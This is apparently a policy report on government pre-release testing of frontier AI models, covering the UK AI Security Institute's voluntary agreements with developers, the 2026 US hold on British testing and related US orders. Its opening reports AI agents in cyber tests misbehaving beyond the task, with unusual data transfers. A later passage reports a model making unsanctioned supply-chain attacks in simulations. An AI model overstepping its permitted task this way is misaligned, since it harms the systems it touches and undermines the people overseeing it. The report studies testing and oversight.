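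AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, as was usual in its cyber tests, so the agents did not break out of a sealed environment. Faulty instructions in some runs also made the task appear to have no permitted solution, but agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. It noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour.

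Cutting off the internet would have prevented these actions, but real attackers use the internet, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that scenarios without it can become unrealistic. AISI tightened its controls on internet access rather than removing it, paused its riskiest cyber tests, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Later that month AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

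A government setting up a new institute would need similar controls before testing such a model, and AISI took about two months to add them to an existing operation. Mistakes at one tester can also cause others to lose access. The American news site WDEZ reported that Anthropic stopped all outside cyber testing of unreleased models for "several weeks" after its own incidents. Anthropic resumed the testing with stricter requirements for outside testers, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

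### The arithmetic of adding testers

If one government gets access, others will ask for it, and each added tester raises the chance of a leak. As an illustration, if each tester had a 1% chance of a serious leak in any year, independent of the others, the yearly chance of at least one among n testers would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is about 5% with five testers and 18% with twenty. Over five years, the chance with twenty testers would be about 63%.

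Leaks may not be independent. Several testers might rely on the same cloud company or contractor, so one flaw could expose them all. If each tester's risk stays at 1%, shared suppliers make a year with no leaks more likely, but they also make it more likely that several testers leak at once. The yearly chance of at least one leak would be 1% if all twenty could only leak together, and 20% if no two could leak in the same year. The 18% figure for independent leaks is therefore close to the worst case.

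Whether every tester has a 1% risk matters more. Attackers can look for the weakest tester, and if nineteen had a 1% risk while a new institute had 10%, the total risk would rise to about 26%. The risk also depends on the kind of access, because a tester who can only send questions has no weights to lose. Twenty such testers may worry a developer less than one that holds a copy of the model.

Twenty governments could instead share one testing site. If half of each tester's risk comes from its people and half from its computers, sharing would lower the yearly risk of a leak from 18% to about 10%, because it removes nineteen sets of computers but none of the people. The risk would fall to 1% only if the whole site were as safe as a single tester, which is too optimistic because twenty delegations would still be coming and going.

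Most of that benefit goes to the developer, whose model would be in one place instead of twenty. But the governments would store all their secret questions together, so a single breach could expose every set. Enclaves would help, since each government could keep its questions hidden from the other governments and the developer.

More testers also find more flaws. Suppose, again for illustration, that each has an independent 20% chance of finding a particular dangerous flaw. Five testers would have a 67% chance of finding it, and twenty would have a 99% chance. Going from five to twenty would add 32 percentage points to the chance of finding the flaw and 13 to the yearly chance of a leak. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the flaw and the leak would each do. The real gain in detection is probably smaller, because testers who use similar methods tend to miss the same things.

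Outside testers find real problems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. In September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. But these results come from one experienced institute and do not show what a tenth tester would add. A new tester is most useful if it looks for something the others do not, as Singapore did with questions about its own society. A government that only repeated AISI's cyber tests would add to the risk of a leak and probably find little new.

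## Voluntary agreements between governments and developers

AISI cannot order a company to share a model, so it relies on what Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe as developers' goodwill. Through it, Britain has had earlier and deeper access than other outside governments are known to have had. The public part of the arrangement is mainly memoranda of understanding, written statements of intended cooperation that usually create no legal duty.

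### What the memoranda promise

In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent ministry, signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on behalf of the British government. Most of the text concerns economic matters such as AI in public services, scientific research and infrastructure, with a paragraph or two on safety.

The earliest of the three, from February, is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). Under it, the two sides "will continue their research collaboration" on AI capabilities and security risks through Anthropic's existing partnership with AISI. That research could include testing, but the memorandum does not commit either side to it and does not mention unreleased models.

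OpenAI's commitment is looser. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025), the two sides agree to improve their understanding of risks. This "may include expanding the existing partnership" with AISI to add "a new technical information sharing programme". Such a programme would give the government information rather than access to models, and the memorandum leaves it optional.

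Only Google DeepMind promised access to models. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (December 2025), the company is to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum does not define "priority" or set a time for access. In 2023 Google DeepMind and two other companies committed to "early or priority access", but the memorandum drops "early". The company could honour the memorandum by giving AISI generous access on the day a model launches. The memorandum lasts 36 months, until around the end of 2028.

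Australia signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026). It provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety institutes, including Australia's, so that both sides have a shared understanding of new capabilities and risks, but it includes no commitment to testing.

None of the four memoranda therefore promises a test before release, and such a promise would not be enforceable. The three British memoranda are all "voluntary, not legally binding", and Australia's is "not intended to have legal effect". The governments also gave up the most obvious reward for signing, preferential treatment. Signing does not help Google DeepMind compete for British public contracts, and Anthropic gets no preference in Australian procurement, grants or regulatory decisions.

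### From first contact to published result

Senior leaders make the public agreements, but testing depends on arrangements made at lower levels. Sunak announced the first promises in 2023, and ministers and chief executives have since signed the memoranda, as Liz Kendall and Demis Hassabis did for Britain and Google DeepMind. DSIT reported in its accounts for 2025–26 that AISI had "secured access agreements with the major frontier developers". The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI both build on existing partnerships, and neither affects any separate binding agreements. A confidentiality contract could therefore bind AISI's staff even though the memoranda are not binding.

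Next, the developer offers a model. The memoranda do not list models, set a minimum number of days or require a developer to give notice of a launch. They also do not specify whether testers get a version with the safeguards off. The company therefore makes most of the choices, and only it knows when a model will be ready. AISI had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and four days with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

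AISI then runs its tests and tells the developer what it found. The developer decides whether to change anything, and launches when it chooses.

AISI usually publishes its test results after the developer has announced the model. Its first results on Claude Mythos Preview came after Anthropic's announcement, and its results on GPT-6.2 Astra came about two weeks after OpenAI's launch. The memoranda do not settle who may publish test results, or whether a developer may ask for changes or a delay. Google DeepMind has a further memorandum with AISI on safety research, which includes joint reports and shared access to the company's models and data (Isaac and Larter, 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*). Joint publication suits research on a common problem, such as how to monitor a model's written reasoning, but it is less suitable for a test of the company's own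 product because the company would have a say in how the results are presented.

If a developer refuses to offer a model, the memoranda provide no remedy. The government can complain in private or name the company in public, as a committee of MPs wanted to do in 2024. It can also wait for the release and test the public version with its safeguards on. The government would need a new law to do anything stronger.

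### AISI's budget, staff and record

AISI has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with drawing skilled technical staff into government for less than companies would pay them. Several other national institutes, including the American one, now use its free testing software, Inspect.

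DSIT said that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by spring 2026. That figure covers all of its testing, so the number tested before release is presumably smaller. The models confirmed to have been tested before release include an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which AISI tested with its American counterpart in late 2024, as well as Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Isaac and Larter write that Google DeepMind has worked with AISI to test its most capable models since November 2023, but they do not say which tests came before a launch.

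The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not appear to want a regulator's powers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it set out the controls it considers most urgent for developers and added that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". It hopes instead to help develop good practice that could later inform formal technical standards. Developers may find it easier to be open with an institute that cannot punish them, but AISI has no power to compel them if they stop being open.

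### Two tests of Claude Mythos Preview

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) two evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April and May 2026, show what this access can produce. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers the first, which had two parts.

One part used capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden flag. AISI sorts the tasks by difficulty and gave each model five runs at the harder levels, with up to 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per run. On expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

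Each of those tasks tests a single skill, whereas a real attack combines many. The other part therefore used "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving near that limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

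The range was in some ways easier to attack than a real company's network, because it had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The sample was also small. Three successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate.

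Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck on the ordinary computer network around the industrial equipment, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

Shah reported that the newer version AISI tested a month later finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. That improvement could easily be luck, because a gap at least that large would appear more than a third of the time even if the two versions were equally good. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that the newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. This is firmer evidence of progress because every earlier model had failed there.

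AISI has not disclosed when its access began, so it is unclear whether either evaluation took place before release. Anthropic kept developing the model after announcing it, and because AISI still had access, it could measure the change in the second evaluation. A single week of access before launch would not have allowed this.

### Whether the findings changed a model or a launch

British ministers say that AISI's work leads developers to fix vulnerabilities. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute's testing had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities in models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, he said the purpose was to work with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely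 used". But Narayan is responsible for the institute, and the number of vulnerabilities found does not show how serious they were or how many the companies fixed.

In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that British and American government testers had found a way round its safeguards so general that the company restructured them instead of patching the one weakness. The same month, OpenAI wrote that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards, and that some had led to engineering fixes. Both companies benefit from appearing to cooperate, but they also disclosed flaws that outsiders would not otherwise have known about, so their accounts are good evidence that AISI's testing has led developers to change their safeguards.

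There seems to be no documented case of a developer delaying or cancelling a launch because of AISI's findings. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale because of its hacking ability, but it had its own test results and announced the decision before AISI's came out. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra within days of tests in which the model solved AISI's hardest range every time. OpenAI had already reached a similar view of the model's abilities and was relying on safeguards to contain them, so AISI's result gave it no new reason to wait.

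A developer may have postponed a launch without telling anyone. But the repairs that the companies have described are the kind they would find easiest to accept, since a better filter makes the product safer to sell and a month's delay helps rivals. AISI's record shows that a voluntary tester can improve safeguards, but not whether it could stop a launch that a company was determined to go ahead with.

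### Agreements and budgets in other countries

Australia's experience shows that a memorandum may deliver little by itself. Its minister signed one with Anthropic six days before the company announced Mythos Preview. *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026), a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, points out that no Australian organisation was in the first group to receive the model. Some joined when Anthropic later expanded the programme, along with organisations from many other countries. The Australian organisations received use access, and nothing indicates that the memorandum led to it.

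Australia was not ready to test the model in any case. In late May the government was still setting up its institute, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The document describes an agreement with Britain to share expertise and good practice in testing. Help from Britain's AISI may at first be more useful to a new institute than a developer's invitation, because without that help the institute would have to learn how to test on a model it could have for only a few days.

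Japan's institute also has a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic, which the company announced in October 2025. It covers evaluation methods and trends in AI, and resembles Australia's memorandum more than Google DeepMind's promise of access to Britain. South Korea's science ministry signed a memorandum with OpenAI the same month, but it concerned possible sites for data centres.

Singapore's institute ran its own private questions on a Google model in the encrypted pilot of 2026. The pilot gave the institute unusual secrecy but not access before release, because the model had been public since 2025.

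Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and Australia belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, including Britain, the United States and the European Union. The members compare methods, and some have tested models together. Membership gives other governments regular contact with the British and American testers who see models early, but it does not oblige developers to share anything, because the members are governments. India is not on the list, so it lacks this regular contact.

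Public evidence of testing before release is much stronger for Britain than for any of these six countries. Funding partly explains the difference. Merchant gives yearly budgets of £66 million for the British institute (AISI), C$10 million for Canada's institute and A$7.5 million for Australia's. In Australian dollars, these are about 132 million, 11 million and 7.5 million, so AISI's budget is twelve times that of the Canadian institute and almost eighteen times that of the Australian one.

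AISI's whole budget comes to about £660,000 a year for each of its roughly 100 technical staff. At that rate, Canada could support about eight technical staff and Australia about six. The comparison is rough because AISI's budget also pays for things a smaller institute could do without. Still, six people could not cover cyber security, biology, loss of control and safeguards at AISI's level.

A test can be cheap to run once it has been built. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve attempts at the Zero Energy range would have cost about $2,000 at the median price, which any national institute could afford. The five months of work that went into the range cost more. Running tests can also become more expensive as models improve. In July 2026 AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" and that cheap ones can understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be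 understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A small institute that stopped its runs early to save money could report that a dangerous model is weak.

A small budget is a reason to specialise. Merchant recommends that Australia's institute concentrate on national-security evaluations, because the country's signals intelligence agency already has many of the necessary cyber skills. A broad programme would repeat work that the United States can get elsewhere. This is sensible advice, but borrowing the agency's experts would take them away from other work, and the institute's budget would not reflect that.

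Merchant also considers the British memoranda stronger than Australia's because she reads each as committing the developer to deploying AI within government. Under the memoranda, however, Anthropic is only to "explore" uses in public services, OpenAI to help "identify opportunities", and Google DeepMind to "explore" solutions. These promises also concern government use of AI rather than access to models before release. Britain's real advantage is AISI's working relationships with developers, which are older than the memoranda.

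### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026 the developers supported another voluntary text, the Dumfries House Principles. The principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles held with AI leaders in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that runs discussions on international affairs, then developed the text in confidential talks that included people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon.

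Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists ten headline principles, none of which mentions testing. The closest are "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design". A developer could cite either as a reason to let AISI test a model, but could also claim to satisfy both with its own tests. Each principle comes with practical implications, and those Thesis9 describes concern matters such as the right to appeal to a human, the protection of children and the effects of data centres on local communities.

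The principles carry no penalties, and the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that their aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system". It is unclear whether companies signed them. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others signatories, but the Ditchley Foundation names the companies only as employers of people who contributed. On the published evidence, the principles add no commitment to give any government a model before release.

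An American pledge from the same autumn is more concrete. LaCasse reports that the White House and leading developers agreed on a deadline of 31 December 2026 for setting up partnerships with third-party evaluators. The penalty for missing the deadline is unknown. An outside government's institute might become one of those partners, but a developer could equally choose a private firm.

The September meeting may have helped British testers more than the resulting principles did. Stan reports that when the government announced in October that AISI would keep testing American models before release, Narayan credited the meeting with bringing ministers and company leaders together.

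### Why developers keep agreeing, and when they might stop

Voluntary access may last because developers benefit from it. AISI's experts test their models at no charge and can draw on national-security knowledge that companies lack. Developers can also tell customers and legislators that a government has examined their models, which is more persuasive than their own assurances. Those that sell, or hope to sell, to Britain's public services have a further reason to stay on good terms with the government, even though the memoranda rule out preferential treatment.

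Some evidence supports this argument. Google DeepMind has worked with AISI since the institute opened, and in 2025 it extended the partnership from testing to wider research. Access has also continued through changes of prime minister and after AISI's own testing incident in 2026.

But developers can increasingly get the same benefits elsewhere. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point to growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits, and Merchant argues that general skill in evaluation is no longer scarce. A company that finds AISI slow or demanding could seek an endorsement from another tester. Testing also takes up staff time in the busiest weeks before a launch, and each additional government that asks for access adds to the work.

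A voluntary system is weakest when a test matters most, because a developer that expects a damaging result can offer the model late, provide a less capable version or withhold it entirely. Three years of cooperation are little evidence of how companies would behave in that situation, since no published AISI finding is known to have stopped a developer from launching a model.

In September 2026 AISI lost access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models for 17 days after the White House asked the companies to withhold them until American agencies had reviewed them. Britain's memoranda with the two companies gave it no grounds to object. Narayan said afterwards that he was "very confident" of testing the latest models, but that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

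More precise wording would help, even if it weren't legally binding. A memorandum could set a minimum number of working days, require notice of each launch, specify a version with the safeguards off and let the institute publish its findings after a fixed delay. It could also require a developer to give written reasons for withholding a model. A company could still abandon its commitments, but it would be clear that it had done so. Google DeepMind's memorandum promises "priority" access without defining it, so a breach would be hard to show.

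## The United States' claim to test first

In September 2026 the White House interrupted AISI's testing through a request to two companies rather than a law. Two years earlier, NIST, the US standards agency, had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. The American and British institutes then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together, and neither had to wait for the other. The idea that the United States should test first emerged in June 2026, once models had become good enough at hacking to worry US security agencies.

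### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a voluntary review and a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities.

The classified process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American signals intelligence, sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials. Under the voluntary review, developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help it choose the "trusted partners" that get early access.

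By its own terms, this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the United States in court, so a foreign government could not sue over when it gets access to a model.

Because the threshold is secret, outsiders cannot tell which models it covers. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises developers of models with strong cyber abilities to expect to have to ask whether their models are covered. The order gives outside governments no way to ask, so they cannot predict which launches will involve an American review. It allows agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not provide for sharing them with allies.

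The order's threshold covers only cyber abilities. A model that was poor at hacking but dangerous in biology would fall outside the order, and a foreign institute could in principle test it without waiting for the United States.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres as independent assessors and having NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Published criteria would let outside governments see whether a foreign institute might qualify. Adding another American assessor might only lengthen their wait, since the Federation accepts that it would take extra time and resources.

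### What the 30 days count down to

Summaries of the order differ on when the 30 days end. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026), published the day Trump signed the order, says they run until models "are released more broadly". The Congressional Research Service says they end when models are released to trusted partners, but later describes the review as a chance to examine models "before public release".

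Under the order, the government would have access for at most 30 days, before developers "release such models to other trusted partners". The clause does not mention public release. Latham & Watkins reads the clause the same way and notes that the order does not define "trusted partners".

An earlier draft, which the White House scrapped, would have given the government access 90 days before public launch, according to The Washington Times (2026). The later version cut this to 30 days, but that period ends when trusted partners get the model. If those partners used it for 60 days before it went on general sale, the government could still see it 90 days before the public did.

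An outside government's place in this sequence depends on whether it counts as a trusted partner. The Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of trusted partners. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. The order neither excludes foreign safety institutes nor entitles them to a place. The US government and the developer choose the partners together, so an institute would probably need the support of both.

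### How voluntary the review is

The administration was already influencing releases before the new framework was due. On 26 June OpenAI said it was restricting the release of a new model at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cyber model. Anthropic needed the approval because of the export directive issued earlier that month. By 30 June, when the government lifted the controls, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations.

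A developer that received a White House request that summer therefore knew that the government could follow it with an order. That may explain why developers complied with requests they had no legal duty to accept. They also had other reasons to cooperate, such as wanting to sell to the US government, and the public evidence does not show which reason mattered most. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how measures like the one against Anthropic affect companies' compliance.

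The legal status of the request made little practical difference to an outside government. Britain's memoranda with the developers are also voluntary. A developer that has to choose between two voluntary commitments will probably favour the government that can block its sales.

### Mythos 5.1 and the hold on British testing

The June order did not immediately end Britain's access to models before release. In the weeks before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 that month, AISI was among the groups that tried to break the model's safeguards, along with the US government and private testers.

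On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, only to approved partners. According to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did not receive the model for testing before release, although similar American organisations did. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out.

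Anthropic said the model was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad. The British government did not complain publicly. The Cabinet Office said AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that week.

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day and that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the institute's lack of access to Anthropic's model.

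The White House's stated reason was to make sure that American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official also told Politico that the United States should go first "because they're American companies", and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). His remark suggests that the hold may also have reflected a dislike of foreign oversight.

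It is unclear when the policy began. If it covered every new model, American agencies must have finished testing GPT-6 Astra before AISI tested it in early September. Otherwise, the official was describing a newer policy as an old one. Kommersant and *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) both present the withholding of Mythos 5.1 as a result of the White House's request. But Anthropic had launched the model without giving AISI access more than three weeks before Politico reported the request. The White House may have asked privately in August, or Anthropic may have guessed what it wanted. Anthropic's statement at the launch shows that the US government already had a say in who received the model.

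### The reversal and what Britain gave for it

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The British government confirmed the next day that testing before release would continue. The hold had been public for 17 days, but AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 for at least 40 days.

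Press accounts of the reversal do not mention any British concession. Butcher, citing the Telegraph, credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. Stan reports that Narayan said Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access, but Narayan's private arguments have not become public. Trump and Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, met at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before the story broke. It is not known whether they discussed AISI.

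Britain does not seem to have softened its public position in return. Narayan planned to warn in a speech on 12 October that developers could not be left to regulate themselves, while Trump has argued that they largely should be. Burnham had promised at the United Nations to pursue common international safety standards.

Other explanations are possible. The hold may have ended as planned because American agencies had finished testing the September models. The Straits Times describes the reversal as part of a softer American attitude to international safety work, and notes that two days earlier Trump's AI task force had said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Most of the public explanation comes from the British side, which has an interest in presenting the outcome as a diplomatic success.

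It is also unclear from the known terms whether Britain would test models alongside American agencies or only after they have finished, since either could count as testing "before release". The United States may have stopped asking developers to exclude AISI without giving up its claim to test first.

### British testing since October

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before the model's launch, so the restored access covered at least one important model. It is unclear whether AISI also had early access to the two models Anthropic released on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

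The British government prefers not to say which models it tests. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had received Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan replied that the government did not give a "running commentary". This discretion may make developers more willing to cooperate, but it also means that an exclusion can go unnoticed by the public, which learned about Mythos 5.1 from a newspaper.

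AISI's four days with GPT-6.2 Astra are weak evidence that it had to wait for the United States to test first, because AISI also had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, before the United States claimed priority.

### How much time a 30-day review leaves

Suppose a developer gives a covered model to US agencies 30 days before its planned release. If the agencies finish after 20 days and a foreign institute then begins its own tests, the institute has ten calendar days, or six to eight working days depending on where the weekends fall. The table shows how this time changes with the length of the US review.

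| American review | Calendar days left for the foreign institute | Working days, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 20 | 14 |
| 20 days | 10 | 7 |
| 30 days | 0 | 0 |
| 30 days, with both testing from the start | 30 | 21 |

Seven working days is more than AISI had with Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra, but only about a third of the 20 in the EU's Code of Practice. At 15.4 hours per attempt, the institute could make 15 consecutive attempts at AISI's hardest cyber range. If all 15 failed, that would rule out only success rates above about 18%. If the institute reported a flaw on day 28, the developer would have only two days to repair a safeguard and test the repair.

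Under the order's wording, trusted partners get the model on day 30, and the public may get it later. A foreign institute that missed the first 30 days could still test the model while partners were using it. If the partner stage lasted four weeks, the institute would have 20 working days before the public launch. It would not have this extra time if the developer released the model to everyone at once.

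The arrangement in the last row of the table allows the most testing time without delaying the launch. American agencies would lose their head start over the foreign institute but keep their full 30 days before anyone else received the model. The developer would have to support two groups of testers at once, as it did in the joint tests of 2024.

### Whether the United States should go first

The best argument for American priority is that a model able to find software flaws is dangerous until people fix those flaws. Each added group of testers raises the risk of misuse or a leak. A few weeks' head start would let American agencies begin repairs while fewer people had the model. The June order provides for a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes. Some of its work would also protect other countries, because they run much of the same software.

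The United States is also more responsible for these companies than any other government. It can direct them by law, and its intelligence agencies know about threats that a developer or a foreign institute may not. If an American model caused serious harm abroad, other governments would expect the US government to deal with the company.

But allies' systems are exposed on release day too. A criminal can use a newly released model against a hospital in Manchester as easily as one in Chicago. Americans repairing common software would not find the weak points in Britain's own systems. Narayan said two pilot projects using frontier AI had found more than 1,000 possible weak points, and the British government has set up a task force to protect its systems from AI-driven attacks.

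The security argument is also weak for some of the September models. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the request covered these models. If so, the White House was still asking the companies to keep them from AISI two days after their launch. AISI would have wanted versions with fewer safeguards than customers get. Withholding those versions may have reduced some risk, but it could no longer keep the models themselves away from attackers.

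Excluding AISI could also make Americans less safe. AISI once helped find a general way around Anthropic's safeguards. If it has to wait to test new models, a similar flaw might remain in a product that American customers are already using. Keeping models within the US government also doesn't remove the risk of a leak. The Congressional Research Service warns that storing sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

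A short American head start on models with new hacking abilities seems reasonable, especially if agencies use the time to fix security flaws. The case for making a close ally wait until after release is much weaker. Britain could test at the same time as the United States and agree to report serious flaws to American agencies immediately, which would preserve much of the head start's benefit.

### The accord with developers

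The White House announced an accord with AI companies and a second executive order on 29 September, during the hold on British testing. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump then announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence leads it, and its members include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

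Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord. It set no dates for its four commitments, but on 3 December the White House published deadlines, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

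The commitments are voluntary, and none of them gives a foreign government a model or an auditor's findings. The companies have set no date for the audits to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor before the auditor has tested anything.

The audits could still be useful to governments that cannot get a model themselves. A developer could give the same report to twenty governments without giving any of them the model, which would avoid most of the added risk of a leak. The governments would need to know how thorough the audit was and who chose its questions. But a developer might cite the audit to refuse a foreign institute's request to run its own test.

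The task force means that an outside government may have to persuade more American offices. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request about AISI, the NSA decides which models the June order covers, and the director of national intelligence now leads the talks with developers. Britain has close ties with all three, but many other countries would struggle to make their case to even one.

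### Proposals in Congress

Congress could replace the voluntary review with a legal duty. The Congressional Research Service cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a discussion draft that would set out frameworks for transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models. The Service describes no role for foreign governments in either proposal.

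A mandatory American test would help outside governments in one respect, because a law could close gaps in the present scheme. The Service notes that a developer can decline to take part, that the criteria may cover too few models, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. Other countries would benefit from any fixes made to the models as a result.

A law could also make American priority permanent. In 2026 the White House lifted its hold on AISI as informally as it had imposed it. If the law required developers to finish an American test before sharing a model, neither a company nor a friendly official could waive that rule for Britain.

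The details of a bill would therefore matter more to foreign testers than whether it made testing compulsory. Congress could let American agencies share results with allied institutes or run joint tests with them, as they did in 2024. It could also set a deadline after which a developer may give the model to others even if the American review is unfinished. The White House announced no such deadline for the hold in September, so AISI could not know how long it would have to wait.

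## Export controls as a barrier and as a route to access

If a developer turns down a White House request, the US government can use export law instead. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if its developer skips the voluntary review, according to S&P Global (2026). The same tools could also help outside governments, because an agency that can require a licence can also grant exemptions or attach conditions.

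### What counts as an export

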